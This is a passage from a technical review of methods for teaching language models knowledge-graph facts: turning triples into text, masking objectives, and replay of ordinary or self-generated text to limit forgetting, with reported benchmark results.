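Raw relation labels need no preparation and keep the fact exact, but the model has to learn what a label such as xNeed means. A template is a fixed phrase that someone writes once for each relation. Writing templates takes an afternoon for the 23 relations of the enlarged ATOMIC, but much longer for the roughly 1,500 in Wikidata. Template sentences helped GPT-2 write better stories in Guan and colleagues' experiment, even though the templates were repetitive.

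The last form works in the opposite direction, starting from a sentence that somebody wrote for another purpose. A second model, trained on the graph, then adds a fact that fits the sentence. The added fact is still a bare label and a clipped phrase, so only the first half of the example looks like ordinary text.

### Sentences written by a model

The largest attempt to rewrite a whole graph as prose is the KELM corpus, which Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020) made from Wikidata in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*. It turns about 45 million triples into about 18 million sentences. To train the model that generated these sentences, they took the opening section of each entity's Wikipedia article and paired a triple with a sentence whenever the sentence contained the name of the triple's tail. This gave them about 8 million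 sentences with matching triples, on which they fine-tuned T5-large for 5,000 steps.

The resulting model invented facts. Given only the dates of birth and death of Neff Maiava, a professional wrestler from American Samoa, it generated the description "an Albanian actor". Wikipedia usually mentions a person's occupation alongside these dates, so the model added one even when the triples didn't include it. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model for 500 more steps on WebNLG, a small dataset in which each text contains exactly the facts in its triples. They also trained a version of BERT on human quality ratings and used it to discard the worst 1% of the output.

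The finished system writes one sentence from up to five triples about the same subject. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with a simpler T5, fine-tuned only on WebNLG, that wrote one sentence per triple. The simpler model wrote "Michelle Obama's height is +71 inch", while the finished system wrote "Michelle Obama is 71 inches tall". Human raters gave the finished system 4.36 out of 5 for meaning and 4.60 for fluency, and the simpler model 4.12 and 4.16. The simpler model did no better when given the same groups of triples (3.97 and 4.15), so most of the gain probably came from the extra training on Wikipedia sentences. Even with the finished system's good scores, a small error rate across 18 million sentences puts many false statements into the training data.

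Agarwal and colleagues compared KELM's sentences with the raw triples in REALM, a model that looks up documents while it answers questions. When text from the graph replaced Wikipedia as the source of documents, the two forms did about equally well (22.6% for sentences and 21.1% for triples on one set of questions, 41.2% and 42.5% on another). When they added the graph text to Wikipedia, the sentences did better by about a point on both sets (41.5% against 40.3%, and 43.9% against 42.9%). They suggest that REALM's representations are biased towards the format of whichever text dominates. Because this experiment tested text that a model reads, it gives little evidence about facts stored in weights. In Moiseev and colleagues' T5 training, where half the data was ordinary text, triples also matched sentences.

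A researcher today would more likely prompt a large language model to write the sentences, though this was risky a few years ago. In *A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation*, Schneider, Klettner and colleagues (2024) examined 150 of the lowest-scoring outputs from several models. About 60% of LLaMA-7B's outputs in that sample were inaccurate, with invented, altered or missing facts, compared with 11% to 13% of GPT-3.5's.

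In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned T5-large with newer models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemma 4, prompted with a few examples. T5 had the highest BLEU, but the prompted models contradicted the triples less often and left fewer of them out. Human annotators checked 220 outputs, two for each of 110 small graphs, and found problems in a similar share of outputs from the two kinds of system. The fine-tuned one tended to garble or omit facts, while the prompted one added details that the triples didn't support.

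For triple training, added details are the more worrying mistake, because the model will learn them as if they came from the graph. An automatic check may miss them. The two language models that Priyanka and colleagues used as judges found omissions and contradictions but missed unsupported additions. A person should read a sample of the sentences before training.

A writer model can also "correct" a triple that conflicts with what it learned in pretraining. *OMNIA* (2026) describes a test with 500 candidate triples, some of them possibly false. When the prompt only asked for a sentence, the model changed the meaning of 8% of the triples. When a longer prompt told it to state each triple as given, whether or not it was valid, it changed none. The same instruction would be sensible when the triples contain facts newer than the writer model, since those can also conflict with its pretraining.

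EntiGraph, a method in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), extracts the entities from a document and has a model write new passages, rather than single sentences, about how they relate to one another. The researchers used this text to continue pretraining Llama 3 8B. They still mixed in ordinary web text at a rate of 0.1 to limit forgetting, so they didn't rely on fluent wording to prevent it.

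### What the model has to predict

The oldest objective is to predict the tail from the head and relation, as COMET does. Training raises P(tail | head, relation).

Infilling can hide any part of the triple. Since T5 learned to restore masked spans in pretraining, this objective keeps the task the same and changes only the text. Zhou and colleagues, who attach inferred facts to ordinary sentences, choose among four masking patterns at random. With the sentence "He wants to cook a meal", the relation xNeed and the inferred fact "to buy ingredients", the patterns would work like this:

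| Masked part | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence | He wants to ____ xNeed to buy ingredients | cook a meal |
| The inferred fact | He wants to cook a meal xNeed to ____ | buy ingredients |
| Both | He wants to ____ xNeed to buy ____ | cook a meal; ingredients |
| The relation | He wants to cook a meal ____ to buy ingredients | xNeed |

They also mask spans containing nouns and verbs more often than other words, because those words carry most of the commonsense content.

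The third objective is to choose the right inference from several options. Tail prediction and infilling train the model only on valid facts, so they never penalise it for accepting a bad one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a man who plans to cook a meal for himself, and ask what he needs for that. The options are "to buy ingredients", "to eat food", "to get prepared" and "to find a job". The first is correct, and the model has to output its letter, A. The second is what he will want afterwards, so it fits the sentence but not the relation. The last two are true needs of other people, one with an exam coming up and one saving for a car.

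### The T5 experiment

Zhou and colleagues built their training data from 10 million sentences sampled from Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each sentence, they picked two relations at random from a list of six (intent, reason, effect, need, want and react) and used COMET to generate an inference for each relation. One inference became the training fact and the other a wrong option in the multiple-choice task. They then trained T5 on infilling and multiple choice together for 100,000 steps.

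They compared this method with several others on T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. After the extra training, they fine-tuned each model on six tests of common sense. CommonsenseQA asks general questions, OpenbookQA covers elementary science, PIQA covers physical tasks and SocialIQA covers social situations. In aNLI the model picks the better explanation for a pair of events, and in COPA it picks the more likely cause or effect. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three random seeds.

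| Training before fine-tuning | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | PIQA | aNLI | SocialIQA | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.88 | 58.20 | 68.14 | 61.10 | 65.1 | 71.4 |
| Infilling on ordinary text | 62.05 | 58.43 | 68.32 | 61.42 | 65.3 | 71.8 |
| Infilling on raw ATOMIC triples | 60.22 | 56.17 | 66.51 | 59.92 | 62.7 | 68.5 |
| Examples made from triples by rules | 63.10 | 57.97 | 68.27 | 60.15 | 65.7 | 72.4 |
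| Tail prediction from ordinary sentences | 61.83 | 56.54 | 67.35 | 60.94 | 64.8 | 71.0 |
| Full method | 64.11 | 61.58 | 72.26 | 64.37 | 67.3 | 73.4 |

Infilling on raw triples lowered every score. The losses were 1.5 to 3.3 points relative to the run on ordinary text, which is the fairer comparison. Relative to untouched T5, each loss was more than 2.5 times its standard error, so chance differences between seeds probably don't explain it. The rule-made examples raised the CommonsenseQA score by 1.2 points but lowered the aNLI score by about 1. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rules suit some tests better than others.

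The tail-prediction row comes closest to separating the effect of wording from the effect of the objective. The model was given heads written as ordinary sentences and had to produce only COMET's short inference. It did slightly worse than the original T5 on all six tests, though the difference was negligible on CommonsenseQA and aNLI. Ordinary sentences in the input therefore prevented most of the damage from raw triples but didn't improve the scores.

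Zhou and colleagues think the triples did harm because they are too short and simple, so the model got worse at reasoning over longer passages. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own examples contain only one sentence and a short phrase. Repetition may matter too. If the run on raw triples lasted as long as the others, the model was trained on each of the enlarged ATOMIC's 1.33 million triples about 77 times, but on each of the 10 million sentences about ten times.

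Losses were far larger when they fine-tuned COMET itself for the six tests. It scored 45.32 on CommonsenseQA and 51.20 on OpenbookQA. This COMET was a BART model trained further on the enlarged ATOMIC, and in a separate experiment plain BART scored 72.31 and 65.80 on the same tests. If the two models were the same size, training on ATOMIC lowered COMET's scores by about 27 and nearly 15 points, even after fine-tuning for the new task.

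### Where the gains came from

The full method uses examples that look more like pretraining text, but one control run suggests that this format doesn't produce the gains when the content is poor. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full method with inferences written by GPT-2 instead of COMET, keeping the sentences, masking patterns and multiple-choice task the same. Scores fell below those of untouched T5 on CommonsenseQA (60.39), OpenbookQA (56.95) and aNLI (60.14), and rose above them on the other three benchmarks by at most 1.4 points.

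The facts from COMET account for only part of the gain, however. CALM, the T5 model trained to rebuild and correct ordinary sentences, uses no knowledge graph. It averaged 66.1 over the six tests, against 64.3 for untouched T5 and 67.2 for the full method. Training without triples thus produced 1.8 points of the full method's 2.9-point gain.

Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. In these runs the full method scored slightly differently (64.57 on CommonsenseQA instead of 64.11), so the figures below, which are averages over the six tests, are comparable only with each other.

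| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Infilling and multiple choice together | 67.8 |
| Infilling only | 67.0 |
| Multiple choice only | 65.8 |
| Infilling first, then multiple choice | 67.7 |
| Multiple choice first, then infilling | 66.5 |

Infilling contributes more than multiple choice. The researchers attribute this to infilling's resemblance to T5's pretraining task, which they believe prevents forgetting. Their results for the masking patterns fit that view. Leaving out the pattern that hides part of the ordinary sentence lowered the average most, to 66.9, and leaving out the one that hides the relation lowered it least, to 67.4. These differences are close to the variation between seeds, though. Restoring part of a Wikipedia sentence is practice at the model's original task, so the method mixes some ordinary text training into the triple training.

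The multiple-choice version is harder to reconcile with it. Outputting a single letter is very unlike restoring missing text, yet the model trained only on this task beat the original T5 on all six tests. These tests also involve choosing between given answers, so practice with that format helps, and a decline in the model's writing would hardly affect the scores.

The effect of order has a similar explanation. Training on infilling before multiple choice scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher on every test than the reverse order. Zhou and colleagues point out that infilling resembles pretraining and multiple choice resembles the downstream tasks, so the better order moves gradually from one to the other. Training may also work best when it ends with the task most like the test. For a story generator, that would mean ending with full sentences or passages, which nobody has tried in this setup.

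Zhou and colleagues tested general ability only for the full method. On GLUE, the general English benchmark on which BERT and RoBERTa lost up to ten points after training on ATOMIC sentences, T5's average went from 83.5 to 83.9. Its score on RTE, where those losses were greatest, rose from 76.2 to 76.8. On CommonGen, which tests sentence writing, BLEU-4 rose from 24.90 to 26.20. The method therefore seems to leave T5's general abilities intact, at least after fine-tuning. But Zhou and colleagues didn't report GLUE or CommonGen results for the model trained on raw triples, so we can't tell whether that model did worse because it lost general ability, or whether training on ordinary sentences prevented such a loss.

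The approach also improved T5-large by 2.3 to 5.3 points and BART by 0.8 to 2.8 points. None of the experiments included writing longer than a sentence.

### Comparisons in newer and larger models

*A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent test of wording alone, found no clear difference. For each of 120 films, the researchers trained a small LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-2B on the film's facts, once with a fixed template of one clause per triple and once with natural prose. They kept the accompanying questions the same. The gains in exact-match accuracy differed by 0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.013 to 0.050). They suggest that a list of facts about one film is already so dense that rewriting it changes little. The test measured only how well the adapters stored facts, so one wording might still harm other abilities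 more than the other.

Near-raw triples can even help a model on tasks close to the graph's subject. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Souihi and colleagues (2026) turned a medical graph with 34.2 million relations into 100 million words of text. The text combined short fragments, such as "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus", with definitions of the concepts. They trained BERT on it for one pass with its original masked-word task. The model improved on five of six biomedical tests, and its score on BioASQ, a set of medical questions, rose from 66.57% to 71.57%.

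BioBERT, a version of BERT already trained on 4.5 billion words of biomedical text, improved on four tests but fell from 79.71% to 75.57% on BioASQ. Klila and colleagues argue that its earlier training already covered most of the information in the graph. That would explain a lack of improvement but not a drop, which looks more like forgetting. However, BioASQ has only 140 test questions, so the drop amounts to about six answers. Klila and colleagues didn't test either model on general English.

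Models seem to recall facts better when the training text resembles the test than when it resembles pretraining text. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) reports about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, with about the same amount of training text for each format. Wikipedia-style articles, which look most like pretraining text, were among the worst formats for teaching facts. Question-answer pairs were among the best, and worked better than articles even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. But for multi-step reasoning, examples of reasoning worked best. The experiments didn't use triples or measure what the models forgot.

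Results in *Autolearn* (2026) suggest that the training format that best teaches a model new facts may be worse at preserving what it already knows. The paper compares a model trained on plain text from a document with one trained on question-answer pairs. On a question about graphene that the original model could rarely answer, the question-answer model was right 54% of the time and the plain-text model 28%. On two questions that the original model could already answer, the plain-text model did better, by 90% to 68% on one about keratin and by 100% to 78% on one about exascale computing. These results come from only three questions in a small experiment.

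Wallat and colleagues found that natural passages did more damage to BERT than template sentences, which counts against the idea that plain text protects against forgetting. Their measure of forgetting is more direct than any test score in Zhou and colleagues' study. The two results would be easier to compare if someone trained T5 on all four forms of the same triples, for the same number of tokens, and measured its loss on ordinary text before any fine-tuning.

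For now, the choice of format depends on what the model is for. Question-answer pairs suit a system that has to recall exact facts. A story generator needs fluent prose and rarely has to recite a triple, so attaching facts to ordinary sentences is safer. This also takes more work, because it needs a second model that can supply good inferences.

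## Replay: mixing in ordinary or self-generated text

Replay trains the model on text similar to its pretraining data alongside the triples, so the loss includes a term for its original task of predicting ordinary text. Attaching facts to ordinary sentences also gives the model some training on that task, but only as a side effect.

### The replay loss

The combined loss is

L = L_new + λ · L_replay

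where L_new is the loss on a batch of triples, L_replay is a loss on a batch of replay text, and λ sets how much the replay text counts. Researchers often skip λ and simply mix the two kinds of example in one dataset. If a share p of the examples is replay text, the average loss is (1 − p) · L_new + p · L_replay, which has the same minimum as the formula above with λ = p/(1 − p). A half-and-half mixture corresponds to λ = 1, and a mixture with 1% replay text to λ ≈ 0.01.

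The earlier example with two weights shows what the extra term does. Ordinary text was a hundred times more sensitive to weight a than to weight b, and training on triples alone moved both weights to 1. With the old loss as the replay term, training settles elsewhere:

| λ | a | b | Loss on triples | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no replay) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 1.30 |
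| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

At λ = 1, training keeps the weight a close to its pretrained value and fits the triples mainly by changing b. This removes 58% of the triple loss with less than 2% of the damage. The triple loss can't reach zero without more damage, because both tasks use a and need different values for it. A large network usually has other weights it can use instead.

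The replay term itself comes in two forms. One is the next-token loss, the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, which rewards the model for predicting the words of the replay text. The other is a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which ignores the words that actually come next and compares two sets of predictions. At each position, it takes the probability q(v) that the original model gives to every possible token v and the probability p(v) that the model in training gives to it:

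KL = Σᵥ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

When the original model wrote the replay text itself, the two forms agree on average. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, give the proof. Averaged over all the texts x that the original model could write,

KL = E[ log q(x) − log p(x) ] = E[ −log p(x) ] − E[ −log q(x) ]

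The first term on the right is the next-token loss. The second depends only on the frozen original model, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Minimising one form therefore minimises the other.

Individual training steps are noisier with the next-token loss than with the KL penalty, although the average step is the same. Suppose the original model gave "road" a probability of 0.7 and "street" 0.3, and training on triples has moved both to 0.5. The KL penalty always raises the raw score for "road" by 0.2 times the learning rate. The next-token loss raises it by 0.5 times the learning rate when the original model wrote "road", which happens 70% of the time, and lowers it by the same amount when the model wrote "street". These changes also average to an increase of 0.2 times the learning rate.

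If the replay text comes from a source other than the model itself, the next-token loss trains the model to imitate that source's writing, while the KL penalty still only keeps the model's predictions close to those it made before fine-tuning.

### SKILL: triples and web text, half and half

Moiseev and colleagues used the next-token form in SKILL, their method for training T5 on Wikidata. Half of their examples were triples with the head or tail masked, and half were passages from C4, the web text used to pretrain T5.

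The base and large versions of T5 trained for 500,000 steps of 1,024 examples, or 512 million examples. Half were triples, enough for about 7.2 passes over the graph's 35.7 million triples. The largest version, T5-XXL, has 11 billion parameters and trained for only 100,000 steps, or about 1.4 passes.

They compared each model with the original T5 and with a T5 that had the same amount of extra web text but no triples. After fine-tuning to answer questions without looking anything up, the XXL models gave these percentages of exactly correct answers:

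| Test | Original | Extra web text | Triples and web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.02 | 44.14 | 47.25 |
| WikiHop | 24.80 | 22.23 | 27.65 |
| TriviaQA, questions that match Wikidata | 53.10 | 52.19 | 54.18 |
| TriviaQA, all questions | 42.21 | 40.99 | 43.54 |
| Natural Questions, questions that match Wikidata | 43.72 | 40.26 | 44.37 |
| Natural Questions, all questions | 32.27 | 31.08 | 32.74 |

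The triples raised scores on every test, by 0.5 to 2.9 points over the original model and 1.7 to 5.4 points over the model trained on extra web text. The extra web text lowered scores on all six tests, and Moiseev and colleagues cite Raffel and colleagues' remark that training on C4 several times may reduce T5's performance. For the base and large versions, though, extra web text raised most scores. Replaying text that a model has already seen can therefore be harmful in some cases.

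On WikiMovies, the small film graph, the same method raised T5-large's accuracy steeply on one-hop questions, which need a single triple, but hardly at all on two-hop questions. Extra web text alone left the one-hop score at 23.53%, about where it started, so nearly all of that gain came from the triples.

Moiseev and colleagues report no run on triples alone and no test of general ability, so their results don't show whether replaying web text protected T5 from forgetting.

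Agarwal, Gawade and colleagues (2023), in *KITLM*, reimplemented the SKILL training for T5-large with a graph of 193,372 triples drawn from US aviation accident reports, then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about the accidents. For replay they used either C4 or the text of the accident reports.

| Training before fine-tuning | One-hop questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.88 | 41.57 |
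| C4 only | 51.38 | 40.65 |
| Accident reports only | 52.04 | 41.73 |
| Triples only | 52.64 | 41.19 |
| Triples and C4 | 54.66 | 41.34 |
| Triples and accident reports | 56.78 | 42.11 |

Training on triples alone gave no gain on one-hop questions. Adding C4 text raised the score by 2.0 points over triples alone, and adding aviation accident reports raised it by 4.1. With 2,131 test questions, the standard error of a difference is about 1.5 points if the samples are independent, so only the 4.1-point gain is clearly larger than chance. Training on the reports alone didn't help, which suggests that the mixture did more than teach extra aviation facts. The researchers attribute the triples-only result to catastrophic forgetting, but they didn't test general ability, and the replay text may instead have kept the model from overfitting to the triples.

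The gap is much larger on WikiMovies, where their triples-only run scored 23.89% on one-hop questions against 71.47% for the mixture. But the 71.47% and the baselines are identical to the figures that Moiseev and colleagues published, so the comparison is probably between two different codebases. The run by Moiseev and colleagues also made about 380 passes over the graph, while the new one had a 20-pass schedule.

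### Mix-review and the skills of dialogue models

The best evidence on replay and generated text comes from an older experiment with encoder-decoder models that did not involve triples. In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2019) pretrained a transformer on 100 million sentences of news to write the next sentence from the previous ones. They then fine-tuned it on collections of conversations with 1.2 to 4.5 million words each and found that this weakened two writing skills.

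One was talking about things the model had read about. They asked each model about 365 trending topics from 2016, such as Deadpool and Pokémon Go, and measured how much its answers overlapped with a short reference description. The pretrained model, prompted in the style of news, scored 0.347 on BLEU-2. After fine-tuning on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, it scored 0.162. Asked about Deadpool, the fine-tuned model wrote only "it 's a popular movie".

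The other was using the context. If a model uses the previous sentences, shuffling their words should make its predictions much worse. Shuffling raised perplexity by 110% for the pretrained model but by only 41% for the model fine-tuned on DailyDialog. The two figures come from different kinds of text, news and conversation, which may explain part of the gap.

Their remedy, mix-review, adds a fresh random sample of pretraining text to each pass over the conversations. The mix-ratio sets the size of the first sample, and the mix-decay sets how much it shrinks with each pass. With 100,000 dialogue utterances, a ratio of 4 and a decay of 0.9, the first pass includes 400,000 pretraining sentences and the second 360,000. A ratio of about 4 usually worked well. Shrinking the sample lets the target task dominate by the end, which fits the general finding that a model adapts most to what it saw last.

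On DailyDialog, mix-review changed the results as follows:

| Measure | Standard fine-tuning | Mix-review |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 on trending topics | 0.162 | 0.261 |
| Rise in perplexity when words are shuffled | 41% | 60% |
| Rise in perplexity when 30% of words are missing | 64% | 108% |
| Perplexity on test conversations | 11.54 | 11.07 |
| Human rating: knowledge | 2.82 | 3.40 |
| Human rating: consistency | 4.28 | 4.75 |
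| Human rating: engagement | 3.84 | 4.27 |

The human ratings come from about 600 eight-turn conversations per model, each about one of the trending topics. The ratings improved by much more than their stated uncertainty of 0.05 or 0.06. Perplexity barely changed, so measuring it alone would have missed most of the benefit. A penalty on changes to the weights recovered part of the loss, but less than mix-review did.

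The recovery had limits. On a set of film scripts, the mix-review model scored 0.396 on the trending topics with conversation-style prompts but only 0.212 with news-style prompts, barely above standard fine-tuning (0.207). He and colleagues say that many of its replies were still dull. Replay also preserves whatever the model learned, good or bad. He and colleagues found that pretrained models were easier to provoke into hostile replies than models trained from scratch, because the pretrained models respond more closely to what the user writes.

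Mix-review protected old skills during fine-tuning on the downstream task, a stage where SKILL used no replay. A story generator could use mix-review both during triple training and during the downstream fine-tuning that follows. The mix-review experiments also directly measured attention to context, the skill most likely to matter over several paragraphs.

### Why replay may protect skills better than facts

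Replay looked much weaker in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021). Jang, Ye and colleagues used mix-review to train T5-large further on news articles from 2020 and 2021, with Wikipedia as the replay text. They then tested it on 17,474 facts that don't change over time, such as which company makes the iPod Touch. Before this training, the model got 24.17% right.

| News used for training | Old facts, no replay | Old facts, mix-review |
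|---|---|---|
| All 221,779 articles, four passes | 12.89 | 13.92 |
| A tenth of the articles, eight passes | 11.86 | 14.36 |
| The earlier half of that tenth, eight passes | 9.68 | 16.13 |

In the main run, mix-review prevented about one point of an 11-point loss. It also made the model worse at learning changed facts. The model answered 6.49% of questions about them correctly, against 10.17% without replay. Mix-review had the worst ratio of old facts lost to new facts gained of the methods the researchers tried. *Online Continual Knowledge Learning for Language Models* (2023) likewise found little difference between mix-review and plain training on T5-large.

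Jang and colleagues' explanation is that a few samples from a huge corpus can't represent all the knowledge in it. Nearly every replay passage exercises grammar and attention to context, but very few mention any particular fact, such as who makes the iPod Touch. Replay may therefore preserve skills better than individual facts. That would explain why it looks better in the dialogue experiments, and would make it a good fit for story generation.

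But the table also shows that replay helped much more when T5 saw fewer articles, up to 6.5 points in the smallest run. Repetition may explain this, since the model lost the most old knowledge in the run with the fewest training steps, which the researchers attribute to seeing the same data repeatedly. Training on a small graph for hundreds of passes is repetitive too, so replay might help more there than the main run suggests.

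Replay did best of all on GPT-2 Large, a decoder-only model. Accuracy on old facts fell from 38.11% to 35.88% without replay and rose to 38.93% with it. This doesn't prove that decoder-only models benefit more, because the GPT-2 runs also used a learning rate ten times lower and a round of light fine-tuning before the test. The researchers suspect that replay let GPT-2 relearn old facts quickly during that fine-tuning.

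Mix-review did little to protect text generation. After further fine-tuning on long-form question answering, T5-large scored 13.57 on ROUGE-L with mix-review and 13.38 without, compared with 13.46 for the original model. On a dialogue task, the scores were 12.73 with mix-review, 13.07 without and 13.92 for the original model.

If the facts most at risk are those that overlap with the new ones, replay could concentrate on them. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) analyse a one-layer transformer that learns facts as triples. They find that training pulls the weights for each token towards a point that depends on how often the token appears with each answer. Replay changes those frequencies and so moves the point, while penalties on the weights only change how fast training reaches it. They therefore select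 the snippets of new text that the model attends to most and have the original model continue them, which produces text containing what it had already learned about the same words. With triples, one might prompt T5 with "telephone" before teaching it a new fact about telephones, then replay the output. This would target the interference between similar facts that Palit and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues described.

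### Self-generated replay

Many developers don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can't replay it. Marek and colleagues show that a language model can generate a good substitute, because it learned to imitate that data. They freeze a copy of the model before training and sample text from it. Each sample starts from a marker for the dataset and continues to a fixed length, with no prompt and no stored examples. They sample at temperature 1, drawing each token with the probability the model assigns it. The proof that replaying this text matches replaying the original data depends on this temperature, since a lower one would favor the model's most typical text.

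In a small demonstration, a 2-million-parameter transformer learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1000. Without replay, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed, much as in the addition experiment of the 1980s. With replay of examples it had generated itself, the model could still do all four tasks.

They then tried ordinary language, pretraining a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of mathematics until it began to overfit. The model forgot least with the KL penalty at λ = 10, and self-written text worked as well as the real pretraining data. The next-token loss did almost as well. With standard fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics but forgot the web text. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot more. Each result comes from one run, but the match between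 self-written and real text is encouraging for anyone without the original data.

Instruction-tuned models pose a further problem because they have learned to answer users and may not be able to write other kinds of text. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the beginning-of-text marker, it produced passages resembling pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and measured forgetting by its average accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and a set of science questions.

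The KL penalty almost eliminated the forgetting, both with self-written text and with substitute text from the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. The next-token loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss forced the model to learn a new distribution on top of Verilog, whereas the KL penalty only held its predictions in place. This matters for BART and any other model whose exact pretraining mixture is hard to reassemble, because replaying similar text with the next-token loss may worsen the forgetting.

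### When replay is not enough

Replay can't prevent forgetting in a model that has no spare capacity. To test this, Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on a mixture of English and Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty on English text. When the model had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, it improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but when it had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse.

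In further runs, models of the same size forgot more if they had been pretrained longer, and among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Under a strong KL penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes. In a related sweep on mathematics, adding replay reduced forgetting far more than making the model larger did. So a model needs some minimum capacity to learn new material without forgetting, but most models in these tests were well above that minimum.

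T5 may be closer to that floor than the 205-million-parameter model was. Jang and colleagues put T5's pretraining at about one trillion tokens. If every size was trained on that many, T5-base saw about 4,500 tokens per parameter, T5-large 1,400 and T5-XXL 90, compared with about 150 for the model that learned mathematics without forgetting. The comparison is rough, because T5 has a different architecture and saw C4 more than once. But it fits SKILL's results on FreebaseQA, where training on triples beat training on extra web text by 0.05 points in the base model, 1.3 in the large and 3.1 in the XXL. Moiseev and colleagues suspect that smaller models struggle to memorise so many triples.

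The learning rate also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them at different learning rates until they reached that loss on Spanish. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but halving the rate doubled the number of steps. Below a certain rate, forgetting stopped decreasing. With replay, a high learning rate caused little forgetting, and the model reached its target loss much sooner. They put new and replayed sequences into the same batch with a single next-token loss, which is the fastest way to run replay.

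Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog test reached a billion. None used an encoder-decoder model or triples, or looked at generated text beyond the replay samples. Although nobody has tested the mechanism on T5, it should carry over, since the KL penalty works on any model that outputs probabilities.

### Choosing the text, the amount and the loss

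For T5 the best source is C4, which is public. A T5 model trained only on infilling can't easily write a passage from scratch, but it can fill the gaps in masked web pages, and a KL penalty on those gaps uses the predictions it made before fine-tuning. The passages should be long, because triples give a model no practice at using earlier paragraphs, and neither would the 256-token sequences that Marek and colleagues replayed in most of their tests.

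Replay can also combine sources. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning the open model Nemotron 3 Super with part of its original post-training data and with answers, including worked reasoning, that the unmodified model wrote.

Substitute text can help the new task even with the next-token loss. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque and mixed in a public imitation of its pretraining data. Accuracy on a Basque test of common sense rose by up to 2%. In controlled tests with 150-million-parameter models, the right amount of replay helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data. They suspect that replay dampens brief instability at the start of fine-tuning and reduces overfitting to a small dataset. They measured only the new task, not what the model forgot, so their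 findings don't contradict the Verilog result. The findings suggest that replay could improve the stories themselves when the story dataset is small.

Estimates of how much replay a model needs vary enormously. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned GPT-2-style models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, 1,500 runs in all. They recommend as little as 1%. Their formula for the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning is

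loss = original loss + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

where D is the number of new tokens, N the number of parameters, p the share of replay, and the other letters are constants for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with more new data and shrinks with a larger model or more replay. Putting p = 0.01 into their fitted constants cuts the middle term about twofold for Wikipedia text and 28-fold for a set of mathematics exercises, which was far from the pretraining data. Short, formulaic exercises are the closest thing in their study to triples, so this is good news for triple training.

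But they stopped each run when the model did best on unseen text of the new kind. Someone who wants T5 to memorise a graph will train for longer, and 1% may then be too little. Other researchers chose much more:

| Experiment | Weight on replay (λ) | Replay examples per new example |
|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues, recommended | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SKILL | 1 | 1 |
| Mix-review, first pass | 4 | 4 |
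| Marek and colleagues, mathematics | 10 | 0.25 |

The method in the last row sets the weight of replay text in the loss separately from the computation spent on it, while mixing ties the two together. With a large λ, a small batch of replay text can have a strong effect on training for little computation, although its gradient is noisier. *Replay on Demand* (2026) sets the share of replay during a single run, which avoids training a model for each candidate share. Without such a method, a researcher can try replay shares of 1%, 10% and 50% on a small sample of triples and compare the loss on ordinary text.

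The choice of loss should depend on the source of the replay text. With real pretraining data, either loss works, and the next-token loss is simpler. With substitute text, the KL penalty is much safer. With text the model generated itself, the two losses are equivalent on average, but the KL penalty is less noisy, which matters most when the replay batch is small.

Making replay a share p of the training data multiplies the number of training steps by 1/(1 − p). A half-and-half mixture doubles the steps, and mix-review with a ratio of 4 multiplies the steps in its first pass by five. Jang and colleagues needed 16 graphics processors for mix-review and four for every other method. The KL penalty also requires running the original model on the replay text, which takes only about a third as much compute as training on it. With a replay batch a quarter the size of the triple batch, the penalty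 adds about 33% to the compute for triple training, plus the memory for a second copy of the model.

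## Weight penalties and learning rate

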